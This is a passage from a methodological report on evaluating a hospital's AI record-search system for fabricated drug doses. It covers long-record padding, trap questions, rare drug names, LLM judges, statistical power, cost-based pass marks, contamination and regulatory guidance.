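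The tester starts with a 20-page extract that contains everything needed to answer each question. As in the padding experiments, the tester then keeps the question fixed and adds pages until the record reaches each test length. Some added pages should be irrelevant, such as blank consent forms, and some should contain plausible wrong answers, such as old doses and doses of other drugs. Someone also has to check that no added page changes the correct answer.

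The tester should also vary the position of the evidence. Moving page 212 ahead of page 64 would reverse the order of the two doses and change the right answer, so it is safer to leave the extract in order and change where the extra pages go. The evidence is at the end of the input if the extra pages all come before the extract, and at the beginning if they all come after it. Testing every question in every position would take many more runs, so the tester can assign each question a position at random and use that position in all versions of the record.

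If the hospital chooses an accuracy threshold beforehand, these runs also give the system's effective context length for each type of question.

### Answerable questions, traps and rare names

A tester can make a question unanswerable by deleting the answer from the record. IMDA describes KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency that removes information piece by piece and checks whether the model still answers. Deletion works for a blood level that appears on only one page. It doesn't work for the current dose of ostravidine, because without page 212 the question still has a correct answer, 40 mg.

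Other trap questions should be about drugs that don't exist. Jung and Gonen's method for inventing terms is designed to accept any list of real ones, so the hospital could use its own drug list. A search of public text would not find the hospital's internal codes, so a pharmacist should also check that the hospital doesn't already use the invented names.

To test vocabulary, the tester replaces a familiar drug name with a rare one throughout the record and the question. The dose must look plausible under both names. If a record listed 25 mg of ostravidine and the name were changed to ibuprofen, the dose would look odd, because ibuprofen tablets usually contain at least 200 mg, and the model might correct it. Using two names for the same drug, or two drugs with similar doses, avoids this problem. The test should use dozens of pairs, because a peculiarity of a single name may affect the result.

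### The complete system and its parts

Staff will use the complete product, so the main test must include its search tool, summaries and standard instructions. Running the bare model on the same questions helps to locate a fault:

| Model given only the relevant pages | Model given the whole record | Complete system | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Search, summarising or the product's instructions |
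| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Length or competing text, perhaps with a search failure too |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The search tool is making up for the model's weakness |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot handle the question, or the answer key is wrong |

The search tool also needs its own test. IMDA recommends measuring *recall*, the share of the necessary passages that the tool finds, and *precision*, the share of the passages it finds that are relevant. It suggests starting with recall, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. That advice is less safe for trap questions, because no passage contains the answer and the tool may return similar ones instead, such as a passage giving another drug's blood level.

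The hospital needs to run each question more than once, because the same input can produce different answers, even with the temperature set to zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes coding tests in which scores at temperature zero still varied between runs, with a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points. The hospital should test at the temperature it will use after deployment and try several wordings of each question.

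### A worked example with four versions

The central test is the four-version comparison of length and vocabulary that no published study has run. Suppose the hospital asks the same 400 trap questions about four versions of its records and gets these invented results:

| Version | Fabrications | Fabrication rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short record, familiar drug name | 12 of 400 | 3 |
| Short record, rare drug name | 32 of 400 | 8 |
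| Long record, familiar drug name | 36 of 400 | 9 |
| Long record, rare drug name | 88 of 400 | 22 |

In the short record, the rare name adds five points. With the familiar name, the extra length adds six. If the two effects simply added up, the last rate would be 14%, so the combination causes eight points of extra harm:

22 − 9 − 8 + 3 = 8

The standard error measures how much such a result typically varies by chance. For this sum, it is the square root of the total of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four versions, where *p* is the fabrication rate and *n* is the number of questions. With 400 questions per version, the standard error is about 3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. The hospital can be fairly sure that the combination does extra harm, but it can't be sure how much.

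With 100 questions per version, the standard error would be about 6 points and the interval would run from about −4 to 20. That interval includes zero, so it would be unclear whether there was any extra harm. If the true excess is 8 points, a test of that size has about a one-in-four chance of detecting it, compared with about three in four for the larger test.

This calculation treats the four sets of answers as independent. Since every version uses the same questions, the tester can instead calculate the excess for each question and average the results, which usually gives a smaller standard error.

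Whether the test shows an interaction also depends on the scale. Many statistical models of right-or-wrong answers compare odds, the chance of a failure divided by the chance of a success. The rare name multiplies the odds of fabrication by 2.8 in the short record. Applying the same multiplier to the long record predicts a rate of 21.8%, almost exactly the 22% observed, so an analysis based on odds would show no interaction. Both descriptions are correct, but percentage points are the better scale here because the hospital cares about the number of fabrications. It should choose the scale before it has the results.

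### How many questions are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a system won't fabricate. Even 300 independent trials without a failure are consistent with a fabrication rate of about 1% on trap questions, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are reasonable for finding common faults but too small to rule out rare ones. At 95% confidence, a system with no failures in 50 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and one with no failures in 200 could have a rate of up to about 1.5%.

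A tester who runs each question several times should average the runs for each question, then calculate the uncertainty across questions, because runs of the same question aren't independent trials. More runs make each question's average more precise. In an example Jarmak cites, they reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital needs to know the accuracy on the wider population, which is less certain.

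Several questions about the same record cause a similar problem, since one confusing record can make the system fail on all of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, called the *design effect*:

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of questions per record, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a record, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The corrected standard error is the original multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If ρ is 0.1 and the 400 questions come from 40 records with ten questions each, the standard error in the worked example rises from 3.0 to 4.1 points, and the interval for the extra harm just reaches zero. With 100 records and four questions each, the standard error rises only to 3.4 points.

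*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with 400 texts, a ρ of 0.1 and a score of 90%, the margin of error was 4.3 points when the texts came in groups of ten and 9.3 points when they came in groups of 50. Evaluators often neglect the effect of grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

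Testing many lengths, positions and drug names also creates false alarms. Among 20 comparisons with no real difference, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The free software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this and can also estimate in advance how many questions are needed.

The full design is expensive. Running 400 trap questions and 400 answerable ones three times in all four versions produces 9,600 answers. Half of them involve long records of 270,000 tokens each, for a total of about 1.3 billion input tokens. A small pilot can catch faulty questions before the hospital pays for the full test, and the hospital can save money by repeating only a representative subset of the questions.

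### Scoring the answers

Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It suits questions with short answers, particularly if the prompt asks for either a dose and page number or the words "not recorded". The matching program must treat "25 mg" and "25 milligrams" as equal. But requiring a fixed format may change how the system behaves, and exact matching can count a wordy abstention as a fabrication, as happened in *ClinTraceBench*.

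A language model can judge free-form answers, but it makes mistakes. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two automatic methods with human labels on 200 answers. A GPT-4o mini judge caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but about a quarter of the answers it flagged were acceptable. ROUGE, an older method based on overlapping words, caught the same share, but 60% of the answers it flagged were acceptable. The study deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers. It also counted refusals as wrong, which would be a mistake in a test with trap questions, where a refusal can be correct.

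The judge model should receive the answer key and the relevant passages, not the whole record, because a long input may degrade its performance as it does the system's. Its instructions should also cover responses in which the system abstains and then adds invented details.

People then have to check the judge, and how often it agrees with a human expert is a poor measure of its quality. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 answers and both fail 5. They disagree on another 10, with each failing 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the answers, but if one is the judge and the other is a human expert, the judge has missed half of the real failures.

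*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking judges against human labels on a representative sample. When failures are rare, such a sample contains too few to measure how many the judge catches. At a fabrication rate of 3%, a random 100 answers would include about three fabrications. Testers should therefore add flagged and borderline answers to the sample, then weight the results to match the full set.

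*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes the judge by two rates that the human labels can estimate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers it flags by mistake. They give a simple correction:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 3%, it would flag 5.8% of answers for the short records with familiar names, nearly twice the true fabrication rate of 3%. The correction recovers the true rate only if the FPR is accurate. The four versions together would produce about 200 flags, so people can read them all.

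The checks must cover each version separately, because the judge's error rate may differ between them. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of proper abstentions in the long records with rare names, instead of 3%, the apparent extra harm would rise by more than five points. The hospital's result would then include the judge's errors on rare terms as well as the system's.

### Setting the pass mark

Fabrication and wrongful abstention need to appear side by side, given the trade-off between them. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions have no answer in the record, that acting on a fabrication costs $1,000 on average, and that looking up an answer after a wrongful abstention costs $10. Two systems give these results and are otherwise equal:

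| System | Fabrication on trap questions (%) | Wrongful abstention on answerable questions (%) | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 30 | $4,700 |
| Forthcoming | 5 | 4 | $5,360 |

The cautious system is cheaper, and would remain so as long as each fabrication cost more than $780. At $500 per fabrication, it would cost $3,700, compared with $2,860 for the other system. The hospital could not have identified the cheaper system from either error rate alone.

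The same costs can set a pass mark:

highest acceptable fabrication rate = acceptable loss per question / (share of questions with no answer × cost of a fabrication)

If the hospital will accept a loss of $2 per question from fabrications, the limit is 2 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 2%. If staff catch half of all fabrications before anyone acts on them, the limit rises to 4%. The hospital should plant errors to measure the share that staff catch, since the court cases show how easily reviewers miss invented text.

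An observed rate of 2% is not enough to pass, because the true rate could easily be higher. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, the hospital can allow at most three fabrications in 400 independent trap questions. A system with a true rate of 1% would fail this test more than half the time, so a larger test would be better because it would fail fewer systems that are within the limit.

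The pass mark should apply to each version of the record, not just the average. If 70% of the hospital's trap questions concern short records with familiar names, 15% short with rare names, 10% long with familiar names and 5% long with rare names, the average fabrication rate in the worked example is 5.3%, even though the rate for one version is 22%. The hospital could still use the system on short records and send the long ones to a person.

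IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results, and documenting the reasons for any later change. It also recommends absolute limits for severe or irreversible harm. For example, a hospital might require an investigation after a single invented dose of a dangerous drug, whatever the overall score.

### Contamination and model updates

A test loses its value if the model has learned the answers or if the hospital has tuned the system to pass. Public benchmarks are most at risk of *contamination*, in which test questions enter a model's training text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST's new testing programme prevents this by withholding the test data from developers. A hospital can keep its questions private, or generate new documents for each test as RIKER does. Roig considers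 success on such artificial documents necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones.

The hospital will probably adjust its prompts and search settings during development. It should use one set of questions for this and keep a separate set unseen until the final test. All questions about the same record should go in the same set.

Approval should apply to one version of the whole system. A new model, a changed prompt or a different search tool can alter the results, so the hospital should record the exact versions and settings and repeat the test after a significant change. It should then compare the old and new systems question by question, using McNemar's test. Suppose the old system fabricates on 36 of 400 trap questions and the new one on 46. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the rates of 9% and 11.5% are too close to distinguish. But if the new system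 fabricates on 14 questions where the old one did not, and avoids fabricating on 4 where the old one did, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

Comparing two runs of the old system before testing the new one shows how much the results vary when the system has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes this kind of check.

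### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance supports most of these steps but gives little help with length or rare terms. IMDA's hallucination tests cover knowledge of the system's own subject, questions outside that subject, and document search. They include no separate test of input length or rare terms, although IMDA recommends testing with unusual cases, misspellings and questions that need different levels of expertise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions context length only as something that may vary between the companies that run a model. The Network's guidance also doesn't cover how to build a new test, which the hospital has to do.

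NIST's documents are mostly general frameworks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft announced in January 2026, covers how to choose, run and report tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft announced that August, describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Neither announcement contains a specific requirement on input length or rare terms.

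Medical-device rules apply only if the system counts as a device, which a simple record-search tool may not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. The paper is a consultation on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, so it sets no new requirements. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November. The law firm Covington (2026) expects the FDA to keep its existing standard of evidence instead of creating a separate one for generative AI.

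The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the proposed assessment would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. This fits the approach of setting a pass mark according to the harm an error could cause. A tool that shows a clerk a page from a patient's record could be allowed a higher error rate than one that orders a drug.

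The FDA already has final guidance on updates to AI medical devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make the changes it covers without a new application each time.

IMDA lists a 2025 draft guide from Singapore for law firms on buying and using generative AI, and is developing a benchmark on Singapore's law. A law firm would still need its own long-document test, because a test of legal knowledge would not show whether a system can find the clause that replaced an earlier one in a 300-page contract file.
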